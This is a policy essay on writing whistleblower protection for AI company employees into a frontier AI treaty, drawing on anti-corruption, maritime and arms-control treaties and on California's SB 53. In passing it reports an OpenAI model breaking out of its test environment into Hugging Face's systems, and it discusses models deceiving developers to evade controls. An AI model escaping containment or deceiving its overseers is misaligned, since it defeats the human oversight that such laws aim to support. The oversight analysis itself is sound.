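# Whistleblower protection for AI company employees as a treaty requirement

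## Why a frontier AI treaty would depend on reports from employees

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish people for reporting wrongdoing or danger they learn of at work. Legislators have usually written these laws for one field at a time, such as the civil service or finance, and since 2025 they have begun to write them for companies that build AI. A frontier AI treaty would be a binding agreement between states to limit or supervise the most capable AI systems. No such treaty is in force. States would make the commitments, but companies would do most of the work that the treaty restricts. If a company broke the rules, its engineers would often be the first to know, and they could lose their jobs for reporting it.

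### From a treaty to a company

A treaty binds the states that join it. A company is not a party, and in most countries it breaks no law by acting against a treaty until the state passes an implementing law, the national statute through which treaty duties become binding on companies and people in its territory. (Some constitutions give a ratified treaty the force of domestic law at once, but even there a prosecutor usually needs a statute that defines the offence and sets the penalty.)

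Member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and each must also prohibit people and firms on its territory from doing so. Britain met that second duty with the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which makes producing a chemical weapon a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Without the Act, a chemist who made nerve gas in Leeds might have gone unpunished, and Britain would have been in breach of the Convention.

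A whistleblower clause would oblige each state to protect employees who report treaty violations. Each legislature would write the protection into law, and national courts would apply it. An employee fired for reporting a violation would sue under that law. If her government had signed the treaty but never passed the law, she would probably have no legal basis to sue.

### What an employee can see

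The most discussed restrictions concern training runs, the long computations in which a developer fits a model to a very large body of data. A run's size can be counted in computing operations, which makes it convenient for a legal limit, although it is only a rough measure of danger. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that works on AI risk, studied how states could check each other's compliance in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They took three example goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a training run above an agreed size, and confirming that a model submitted for testing is the genuine one.

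Satellites can photograph a large data centre, its power lines and its cooling plant, but they are much less useful against a developer that spreads the work over many ordinary-looking sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that covert data centres may be hard to detect, and they would rather track the chips, whose supply chain is narrow. They worry about distributed training, in which separate clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. If each chip sustains $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, a site with 5,000 chips needs about fifteen months to reach $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold at which California's law begins to apply. Five such sites would need about three months, ignoring the losses from linking them.

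Declared records are hard to check. Under what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and a verifier checks that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Checking the register properly means re-running some of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart describe as "a tall order".

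A treaty might cap the training of any one model at $10^{26}$ operations. A developer could train a model with $0.8 \times 10^{26}$, log the run as finished, then load the saved model and train it with another $0.8 \times 10^{26}$ under a new project name. The register would show two lawful runs, and all the chip-hours would be accounted for. But the engineer who loaded the saved model would know that the two runs produced one model that was well over the cap. A colleague who prepared the copy for government testing would know if it differed from the version customers use.

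Scher and Thiergart judge that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are likely to be effective, have strong precedent, and can check claims about models, development practices and chip production. Their expert judgement draws on earlier literature and conversations with specialists, and no one has tested it on an AI agreement. Timing strengthens the case for these methods, because most of the technical methods in their survey need years of research before anyone can use them, while a protected route for reports needs a statute and an office to receive them.

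Employees would not be a treaty's only source, because inspectors with physical access to data centres could do some of the same work, as Scher and Thiergart themselves stress. A more serious reason for caution is that the adversary Scher and Thiergart have in mind is a well-resourced state that cheats on purpose, and such a state also controls the courts where a punished employee would seek help. The legal protection discussed here is therefore most useful where a company hides something from its own government, and least useful where the government is helping to hide it.

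### The basic terms

If the engineer in the example tells someone, she becomes a whistleblower, a person who reports wrongdoing or danger they learned about through work. Her report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids her employer to punish her for making it. That depends on what she reports, whom she tells, and often whether a reasonable person in her position would have believed it. Under the reasonable-belief test, she keeps her protection even if she turns out to be wrong.

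Retaliation is any harm an employee suffers because she made a report. Dismissal is the obvious form, but a lawsuit, the loss of company shares or an informal warning to other employers can do as much damage. The competent authority is the national body that the law names to receive reports and act on them, such as a labour inspectorate or an AI regulator. A treaty would probably also create a treaty body, an international organisation that administers the agreement and checks compliance. A statute may protect a report to the competent authority but not the same report to the treaty body.

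### The "Right to Warn" letter

Whistleblower protection entered AI policy largely through an open letter. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed it.

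The signatories argued that AI companies hold a great deal of private information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, with only weak duties to share any of it with governments and none to share it with the public. Without effective government oversight, they said, staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking out. Some also feared retaliation. OpenAI had at first made one departing researcher's equity conditional on a promise not to criticise it. "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity," the signatories wrote, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

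They asked the companies to make four voluntary promises. The first three were to end agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and to support a culture of open criticism that still protects trade secrets. The fourth was not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. They accepted that staff should use the anonymous route first once an adequate one exists. A company that declined would have broken no law.

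US law may still not protect an AI company employee who warns of a danger that breaks no law. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether US law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger", but only when government employees make them. Private-sector protections generally apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of legal violations. The paper advocates a stronger federal statute, but Gantt, a Harvard Law School student writing on the labour-law site OnLabor, describes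 existing protections in much the same way.

A treaty would only partly solve this problem. Once an implementing law bans undeclared training runs, an employee who reports one is reporting an illegal act, and an ordinary whistleblower statute may well cover her. But after a state signs the treaty and before it passes that law, only the state can be in breach, so she has no illegal act by her employer to report. An ordinary statute also would not help with dangers that the negotiators failed to foresee, which may include some of the most serious ones because AI systems are changing so fast. A state could therefore join a frontier AI treaty, keep its ordinary whistleblower law, and still leave people in the position that the thirteen signatories described.

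### Two laws that serve as models

California moved first. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for expert advice in September 2024, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named whistleblower protections as one of the main instruments for transparency, because they can reveal more than developers choose to disclose. The report endorsed no particular bill. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which added whistleblower rules to the state Labor Code for staff of frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The rules protect only certain employees, and cover their reports of violations and of very grave dangers.

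The EU Directive, formally Directive (EU) 2019/1937, is older and covers many industries. It requires every member state to pass its own law protecting people who report breaches in listed areas of EU law, so it is structured like a treaty with implementing laws. However, the European Commission can take a state to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to pass such a law, and a frontier AI treaty might have no such court.

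### Where treaty talks stand

As of early December 2026, frontier AI treaties are still only proposals. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no limit on training. Private research groups have drafted treaty texts for frontier AI, while governments have been discussing something looser.

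The talks between the United States and China matter most, since companies in those two countries train most of the leading models. In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its purpose was to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve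 humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

Nothing in those accounts would limit what a company may train. Employees still matter to the alert channel, because a government can pass on only the incidents it knows about. If a company conceals an incident, someone inside has to report it before the US or China can alert the other.

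Multilateral efforts are at an earlier stage. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a special summit on AI safety in Barbados by urging states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The summit did not aim to adopt a treaty or binding rules, according to the Romanian agency Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

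British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* outlines four parts: human control over AI systems, openness by developers about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Leaders would sign the compact at a summit in November 2027. It is unsettled whether it would bind anyone, and Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasted the plan with President Trump's dismissal of the need for international guardrails. Without the United States, the compact would not cover OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

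### The question and its parts

The question is whether a frontier AI treaty should require each state to pass a law protecting employees who report violations, and what that law would have to contain to work. No treaty text has been agreed, so the case for a whistleblower clause has to rest on existing laws, other treaties and the private drafts.

States have accepted comparable duties before, for instance in anti-corruption treaties, and the wording of those duties is the natural place to start. The law must then define which people and reports it protects, and how it treats secrecy contracts, company equity and official secrets. It must also specify where employees may report, who keeps their names confidential, who has to prove whether a dismissal was retaliation, and what an employee who wins gets back. Even a well-drafted clause will protect people unequally, because courts and labour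 law differ so much between countries. Reporting directly to the treaty body raises a further difficulty, since the reporter may be giving a foreign organisation information that her own government treats as secret. The remaining questions are how often such protection brings violations to light and how strongly the treaty should bind states to provide it.

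## How existing treaties oblige states to protect people who report

For more than forty years, states have written treaties that include protection for people who report. *Whistle-blower protection* (2026), a slide deck from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), has a timeline running from a 1982 labour convention to the first UN resolution on "reporting persons". How much each text requires of states depends mainly on its verb. A state that "shall prohibit" retaliation must act or break the treaty, whereas one that "shall consider" a law can comply by considering it and then doing nothing.

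The table lists the clauses from weakest to strongest. Its last column shows which of the United States, China and the United Kingdom, home to most of the best-known frontier developers, have joined each treaty.

| Clause | Operative words | What it leaves to the state | Joined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Convention against Corruption (2003), Article 33 | "shall consider incorporating into its domestic legal system appropriate measures" | Whether to legislate at all | US, China, UK |
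| Civil Law Convention on Corruption (1999), Article 9 | "shall provide in its internal law for appropriate protection against any unjustified sanction" | What protection is appropriate, and the remedy | None of them |
| Aarhus Convention (1998), Article 3(8) | "shall not be penalized, persecuted or harassed in any way for their involvement" | How to prevent the harm | UK |
| ILO Convention 158 (1982), Article 5(c) | complaints "shall not constitute valid reasons for termination" | Every harm short of dismissal | None of them |
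| Maritime Labour Convention (2006), Regulation 5.1.5 | "shall prohibit and penalize any kind of victimization" | The size of the penalty | China, UK |

All three countries have accepted the least demanding clause. None has accepted either of the two clauses that cover private-company employees in general, and the United States is a party only to the first treaty in the table.

### The duty to consider

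Article 33 of the UN Convention against Corruption, which had 184 parties by April 2018, covers "any person" who reports, so it includes contractors as well as employees. It concerns any unjustified treatment, not only dismissal. The person must report in good faith and on reasonable grounds to the competent authorities, and the report must concern an offence established under the convention. An accountant who told only her own manager about a bribe would not be covered.

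The strength of the duty in Article 33 depends on the words "shall consider". A training paper from UNAFEI, a UN institute in Japan for criminal justice officials, sorts the convention's duties by their wording. "Shall adopt" means that a measure is mandatory. "Shall consider adopting" means that states are urged to make a genuine effort to see whether the measure would be compatible with their legal system, and "may adopt" means that it is optional. On that reading, a government that seriously studied whistleblower protection, found that it conflicted with its employment law and dropped the idea would have met its duty under Article 33.

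The first drafts were firmer. Negotiators began work in Vienna in January 2002 with proposals from several governments. UNODC's *Travaux préparatoires de las negociaciones para la elaboración de la Convención* (2012), the official drafting record, reproduces them. Austria and the Netherlands wanted states to protect informers and witnesses who testified in criminal proceedings. Mexico added administrative proceedings, while Colombia and the Philippines mentioned only witnesses. Turkey's text offered the most protection to people who only report. It would have required each state to protect people who reported certain corruption offences or otherwise helped investigators, whether or not they testified. Its wording closely follows Article 22 of the Council of Europe's Criminal Law Convention on Corruption, opened for signature in 1999, so the negotiators already had a European model of a firm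 duty.

In June 2002 six governments, including Turkey, submitted a merged text. It kept protection mandatory for witnesses and experts but moved people who had reported in good faith without testifying to a fourth paragraph, which asked states only to consider extending the same measures to them. India wanted a definition of whistleblowers and effective protection for them, including people whose information prevented a corrupt act, but the final text has neither. In January 2003 an informal working group under Egypt gave reporters their own article, but states still only had to consider protecting them. In the next English draft from UNODC, states "shall take appropriate measures" to protect witnesses and "shall consider" measures to protect people who report.

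The drafting record does not explain the softer wording. The committee could not afford summary records, and the long footnotes that the secretariat wrote to compensate give no reason for the change in these two articles. The sequence does suggest an explanation. Von Soehnen (2018), a UNODC official, writes in *Whistle-blower protection and the implementation of article 33*, a paper prepared for a UN expert committee, that lawmakers still tend to merge whistleblower and witness protection. Witnesses mainly need physical safety and procedural safeguards around a trial, while whistleblowers mainly need confidentiality and, if that fails, job protection.

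The early drafts treated witnesses and people who report together. When the negotiators separated the two groups, they kept a firm duty only towards witnesses. Governments had already promised to protect witnesses in the UN convention on organised crime of 2000, so this added little to their obligations. A firm duty towards people who report would have affected the employment law of every member. Some delegations may have objected for that reason, though this is an inference from the drafts.

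### What the reviews of Article 33 found

Governments review each other's compliance with the convention, and the first round of reviews covered Article 33. Von Soehnen reports that about 70 percent of the states reviewed received a recommendation on it. Some were advised to consider adopting or amending a law, others to bring scattered provisions into one framework or to apply existing rules better. These recommendations show that reviewers saw room for improvement, but they are weak evidence of a breach, because Article 33 requires so little that a state could hardly breach it.

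Von Soehnen still credits the reviews with some effect. Several governments followed up, the number of whistleblower laws was growing by 2018, and the European Parliament cited Article 33 in its 2017 resolution calling for an EU directive. She also names other causes, including large scandals and regulators' growing recognition that insiders' reports lead to investigations. Her office runs the review process and so has some interest in its success, and nobody can say how many of the new laws would have passed without the reviews. Many countries still had hardly any court rulings on whistleblower protection, and the bodies that received reports often did not count them.

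In 2023, twenty years after negotiators settled the text of UNCAC, the Conference of the States Parties, the meeting of governments that oversees the convention, had before it a draft resolution on reporting persons. The draft still described Article 33 as requiring states to consider protecting them. The UNCAC Coalition's *From Principle to Practice*, a 2025 civil-society survey, drew on legal experts and campaign groups in 31 countries. It found that retaliation was a widespread concern and that most systems were fragmented or short of resources. The Coalition campaigns for stronger laws, and the 31 countries surveyed are a small share of the convention's membership, but von Soehnen had described much the same gap between law and practice from inside the UN.

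### Firm duties on employment

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, set a firmer rule in Article 9 of its *Civil Law Convention on Corruption*. Each party's law must protect employees who have reasonable grounds to suspect corruption and report it in good faith to "responsible persons or authorities". That phrase is broader than the UN text's "competent authorities" and can include someone inside the company.

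The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Civil Law Convention on Corruption* (1999) lists dismissal, demotion and anything else that holds back a career as examples of an unjustified sanction. Malicious reports get no protection. It also says that a whistleblower's report should not count as a breach of the duty of confidentiality. This matters a good deal in an industry that relies on secrecy contracts, but it appears in the commentary and not in the article.

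Article 9 leaves a good deal open, however. The explanatory report says only that a law "could, for instance" provide for compensation from the employer. It also says that employers should not punish people *solely* because they reported, which leaves room for a company to cite poor performance as a second reason. Article 9 does not say who must prove the motive. It also covers only employees. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which advises the governments, had proposed adding "and third parties", but the governments left those words out.

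The convention is not self-executing, so an employee can sue only under her state's implementing law. The same would probably be true under a frontier AI treaty. States could write that law differently, and those that already met the standard did not have to do anything.

Two features of the convention could carry over to an AI treaty. It needed 14 ratifications to take effect, unusually many for a Council of Europe civil law treaty, because some governments feared that acting first would penalise their own companies. Governments with frontier developers could easily make the same argument. Any state that ratifies also automatically joins GRECO, the Council's anti-corruption monitoring group, so it cannot accept the duty to protect people who report while refusing to be monitored. The monitoring has been less thorough than this arrangement would suggest. According to a 2009 paper on GRECO's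 work, the group had by then covered whistleblower protection only indirectly, in an evaluation round about public administration.

ILO Convention 158, from the UN agency for labour standards, requires employers to have a valid reason to dismiss anyone and lists reasons that are never valid. Under item (c), an employer may not dismiss a worker for filing a complaint or taking part in proceedings against the employer over violations of the law, or for turning to the administrative authorities. The violation need only be alleged. A dismissed worker can appeal to an impartial body, and the state must place the burden of proving a valid reason on the employer or let that body decide on all the evidence.

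The protection covers only dismissal. An employer could cancel a researcher's bonus or move her off the project without violating Article 5(c). Von Soehnen notes that only 36 states had ratified the convention by 2018, though many more have a similar rule in their labour codes. She hopes Article 5(c) can serve as a fall-back until fuller protection exists.

National courts can apply a firmly worded treaty directly, as France's did with ILO Convention 158, which requires a valid reason for dismissal. In 2005 the French government let small firms dismiss new staff during their first two years without giving a reason. An ILO committee found this incompatible with the convention, and in 2008 France's highest civil court relied on the convention to rule for a dismissed worker. The case did not concern a whistleblower, but it depended on the same principle of valid reasons. The convention would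 be hard for the United States to accept because it conflicts with at-will employment, the usual American rule that an employer may dismiss workers without giving a reason.

### Seafarers and environmental campaigners

The Maritime Labour Convention, in force since 2013, sets working and living standards for ships' crews. Its complaint rules are more practical than those in the anti-corruption treaties. Seafarers can complain to the captain or go straight to outside authorities. The shipowner must give each of them a copy of the procedure, with contact details for the authorities and the name of someone on board who can give confidential and impartial advice. The convention defines victimisation as any adverse action, by any person, over a complaint that is not manifestly vexatious or malicious, so crew members do not have to show good faith to be protected.

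A seafarer can also complain in a foreign port, where officials must keep the complaint confidential and inspectors can detain a ship for serious breaches, so enforcement does not depend wholly on the state whose flag the ship flies. This suits shipping because even ships registered in states with lax enforcement have to call at foreign ports. An AI treaty could copy the complaint procedure much more easily than the foreign inspections, because a data centre does not move and its own government decides which inspectors can enter. The rules also cover only breaches of the labour convention itself, so they do not protect an engineer who reports illegal dumping of oil.

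The Aarhus Convention gives the public, mainly in Europe and Central Asia, the right to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and go to court. Article 3(8) forbids punishing people for using those rights. The article protects campaigners more clearly than employees. A chemical worker who requests official emissions data is exercising a right under the convention, but she may not be if she hands over her employer's confidential files.

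The Aarhus Convention stands out for how it handles complaints. Its compliance committee hears cases from members of the public, and it found that Belarus had harassed activists who opposed a nuclear power station. In 2021 the other parties voted to sanction Belarus by suspending its special rights and privileges under the convention. Belarus withdrew in 2022, which left the activists with less protection than before.

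The parties also created a faster procedure in 2021. The following year they elected Michel Forst, a French human rights expert, as the first special rapporteur on environmental defenders. Anyone who faces punishment or an imminent threat can write to the rapporteur, who can contact the government at once or go public. He cannot order a government to stop, but his letter can arrive within days, while a finding by the compliance committee takes years. The letter would be more useful to an employee who has just lost her job, her access to company systems and perhaps her visa.

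### Ship pollution and the American reward

MARPOL, the main treaty against pollution from ships, obliges states to ban violations and to set penalties "adequate in severity to discourage violations", but it neither protects nor rewards crew members who report them. The United States rewards informants under its implementing law, the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships.

A ship's engine room collects oily water. Under MARPOL, the crew may pump it overboard only after a separator has cut the oil to 15 parts per million, and an engineer must log each operation in an oil record book. Cleaning the water takes time and money, so some crews fit a bypass, called a "magic pipe", and write false entries. Usually only the crew sees this. The United States generally cannot prosecute a foreign ship for dumping on the high seas, but it can prosecute the company when the ship enters an American port with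 a false record book. The judge may then award up to half of the fine to whoever gave the information that led to the conviction.

In August 2013 a newly hired engineer on the cruise ship *Caribbean Princess* discovered a magic pipe, left the ship at Southampton and told the British maritime agency, which passed the evidence to the US Coast Guard. Princess Cruise Lines pleaded guilty and paid $40 million, and in 2017 the judge awarded the engineer $1 million. In 2007 a Boston court gave twelve crew members $437,500 each in a $37 million case against the tanker company Overseas Shipholding Group. These are among the largest cases. A typical fine is far smaller, and several sailors may share the award, but even a modest share can exceed years of a seafarer's wages.

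The National Whistleblower Center, an American group that campaigns for such rewards, reviewed about a hundred of these prosecutions and credits whistleblowers with roughly three-quarters of the convictions. The figure calls for caution because the group has an interest in the result. It also covers only cases that reached court, so it cannot show how many polluting ships went unreported. Still, a high share is to be expected when the offence happens out of sight and the offender keeps the only record.

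The Act allows a reward for the informant but does not forbid a shipping company to dismiss him, and prosecutors who ask for large awards have cited the risk that he will never find work at sea again. Payment is also at the judge's discretion, so he cannot count on it when he decides whether to report. In 2003, according to UNODC, South Korea proposed a related idea to the UN negotiators, that people whose reports led to the recovery of public money could apply for a reward, but the convention did not include it.

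For a frontier AI treaty, the nearest parallel is the prosecution of false records. A developer that had to register its training runs would keep something like an oil record book, and its engineers would know whether the entries were accurate. A state could prosecute false entries when the company sold its model there, without proving what had happened in a foreign data centre. MARPOL did not require the United States to build such a system, and most other parties have built nothing like it.

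### Arms control

Arms control depends on detecting deliberate concealment, yet the main treaties leave the protection of people who might reveal it to national law. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks their nuclear material against declared accounts. If routine visits do not settle the agency's doubts, it can request a special inspection. Neither the treaty nor the standard safeguards agreement has a clause on informants. A technician who told the agency about an undeclared enrichment plant would still be subject to her own state's secrecy laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has no clause on workers who report violations.

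Mordechai Vanunu, the best-known nuclear whistleblower, had no treaty to invoke. In 1986, Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona reactor, gave the *Sunday Times* photographs and details of the country's weapons programme. Israeli agents seized him in Rome, and an Israeli court sent him to prison for 18 years, more than half of which he spent in solitary confinement. Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he was not reporting a breach of it, but nothing in the treaty would have prevented his prosecution even in a member state.

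The physicist Joseph Rotblat argued for what he called societal verification, under which a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would require each state to make reporting violations to an international authority both a right and a duty of its citizens. The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention took up the idea. It would have obliged individuals to report violations and entitled them to protection if they did. Lawyers, scientists and doctors drafted the convention, Costa Rica circulated it at the United Nations in 1997, and a revised version followed in 2007.

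The draft's duty to report was more radical than its protection for informants, since none of the treaty clauses discussed above makes silence an offence. Such a duty could help an informant, who could say that the law left her no choice, but it would also expose junior staff to punishment for failing to recognise a violation that their superiors had hidden from them. States never negotiated on the draft. When most of the world's governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, they included a duty to pass criminal laws but nothing on informants. The nuclear-armed states did not take part. Drafts of frontier AI treaties have again raised the question of reports to an international authority, which a later section covers.

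### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI, and it has no article on whistleblowers. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature. It takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. At the end of 2025, too few had ratified it.

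The convention does require remedies for people whose human rights an AI system has violated, including an effective way to complain to the authorities. This provision does not cover an engineer who wants to warn of a dangerous model but has suffered no such violation herself. The convention also largely excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of what an employee of a frontier developer might want to report, such as an undeclared training run, happens at that stage.

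## Who is protected, and for reporting what

Most of the treaties described above let each state decide which people and which subjects its whistleblower law covers. A person who reports has to qualify on both counts. If the law doesn't cover her subject or her type of contract, an American employer can usually dismiss her for an accurate and important report.

Legislators have set these limits very differently. California has a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, and SB 53 adds special rules for frontier developers. New York's general law, section 740 of its Labor Law, also covers dangers. The EU Directive covers breaches in listed areas of EU law. AWPA, a bill in the US Congress for AI workers, would cover both breaches and dangers.

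| Law | Breaches it covers | Dangers that break no law | People it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | Any local, state or federal law | None | Employees |
| SB 53 | SB 53's own duties | Catastrophic risks, narrowly defined | Employees who deal with critical safety incidents |
| New York section 740 | Any law, rule or regulation | Substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Employees and individual contractors |
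| AWPA (not in force) | Federal law, where AI is involved | Substantial and specific dangers that the company has not properly addressed, and security lapses | Employees and independent contractors |
| EU Directive | Listed areas of EU law, including the EU AI Act since August 2026 | None | Almost anyone with a working connection to the organisation |

### Reporting a breach of law

Section 1102.5 covers the widest range of breaches. An employee in any industry may report a suspected breach of any local, state or federal law to a public body or to someone in the company with the power to deal with it. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the research institute LawAI, rates it the most important existing protection for staff of frontier developers, most of which have their headquarters in California.

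An employee can be protected even if the person she tells already knows about the breach. In 2023 California's Supreme Court held that the state's whistleblower law covered a nightclub bartender who had complained about unpaid wages to the owner, who already knew he had not paid her. An engineer who confronts the manager who ordered a false training record would be in much the same position.

A law that protects reports of legal violations covers only what legislators have regulated, and before SB 53 took effect in 2026, frontier developers in California had few AI rules to break. The Act requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk,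 and they may not make materially false statements about that risk. An employee who learns that her company skipped a test promised in its framework can now report it as a breach of law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counts this as the Act's main success. Any employee can make such a report, because section 1102.5 still covers staff who fall outside SB 53's own whistleblower rules.

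These duties mostly apply only after harm has happened. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to injury or property loss; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that injures or kills someone; and deception by a model to evade its developer's controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. Only the deception case can be reportable before harm happens, so an employee who sees another kind of incident coming has no missed report to complain about. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 hurt nobody, so it would probably have counted only if the OpenAI model had deceived its developer in that way.

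Congress could also remove many of these duties. The FRONTIER Act, House bill H.R. 9925, would bar states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Section 1102.5 would survive, but Californians would have far fewer AI rules whose breach they could report. According to an explanation that the bill's co-sponsor Lori Trahan published on 19 November, more protective state laws would stand, so the bill's effect on SB 53 is unsettled.

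### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

LawAI gives the example of a company whose tests show that a model, once a user has bypassed its safeguards, can be extremely helpful to someone making a biological weapon. If the company releases the model anyway and breaks no rule by doing so, Section 1102.5 does not protect the tester who tells the government.

New York closed this gap for every industry in 2022. Employees there may report conduct they reasonably believe poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and LawAI notes that significant harm to a single person can be enough. Illinois has a similar rule. The quoted phrase comes from the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, and the appeals court that hears cases under that Act considers how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. A researcher who thinks AI is advancing too fast would fail this test,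 but one who has logs of a particular model giving workable instructions for a nerve agent might well pass. Grave dangers that are improbable or some years away, including many of the risks in the "Right to Warn" letter, are much harder to fit.

SB 53 is narrower. It protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. The definition, as FindLaw, a legal reference site, reproduces it, has several parts. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must come from a frontier developer's work in developing, storing, using or deploying a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model. The model would have to contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. All of that harm must arise from a single incident in which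 the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The Act then excludes risks from three sources: information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving both the model and other software if the model did not materially contribute.

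The numerical threshold has drawn the most criticism. The danger must be to more than 50 people, so, as LawAI points out, a danger to 49 does not qualify. LawAI expects the threshold to discourage reports because the harm from a new and uncertain risk is hard to estimate, and it knows of no precedent for the figure. The legislature lowered the threshold from the 100 people set in an early draft.

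The single-incident rule could exclude even larger harms. Ten separate cyberattacks on hospitals by a model acting alone, each killing 20 people, would cause 200 deaths, and a developer could argue that no one incident had killed more than 50. The list of pathways excludes more. If a person directs the model to carry out a cyberattack, the second pathway does not apply, however many people are hurt. LawAI also imagines a model that gives excellent guidance on conventional explosives and terrorist attacks, while the company publishes false claims about its tests. LawAI wrote this about the draft, but conventional explosives are missing from the final list as well. (The false claims might now be a breach of SB 53, if they amount to false statements about catastrophic risk.)

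Princeton researcher Sophie Luskin objects to the federal exclusion. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), she points out that the atomic bomb tests in Nevada were lawful federal activity and still greatly harmed people's health.

Ordinary product safety falls well outside the definition. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company says her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal, and she disputes its account. Child-safety concerns about a product do not fit any of the three pathways, so SB 53 probably would not have covered her report unless the launch also violated the company's own framework or another SB 53 duty.

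Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, recommend protecting reports of danger however the harm might occur, ideally using New York's wording. As a fallback, they would accept SB 53's figures without its list of pathways to harm. Much of the criticism of these laws comes from a small circle of advocates. Koch runs a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, Ganz and Koch co-wrote the analysis of AWPA discussed below, and LawAI has featured Ganz's work. But most of the advocates' points concern the wording of the statutes, which anyone can check.

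### The case for a limit

LawAI itself argues for some limit on which disclosures are protected. If the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's weights or algorithms by hiring one employee who had access to them. A public account of a dangerous capability might also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

Both arguments are strong against protecting publication but much weaker against protecting an employee who confidentially tells an authority about a danger to 30 people. A legislature can address them by restricting who may receive a report, as SB 53 already does, while leaving what may be reported fairly open.

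A better reason to define protected reports narrowly is predictability. Staff of frontier developers often argue about risk, and many are paid to do so. If any sincere worry about a model were protected, a company that dismissed a poor performer could face a claim based on a memo the employee wrote the month before. Courts would also have to decide which dangers are serious in a field where experts disagree widely. New York's law applies a broad test to every employer in the state, which suggests that a broad test can work, though legislators did not write it with AI companies in mind.

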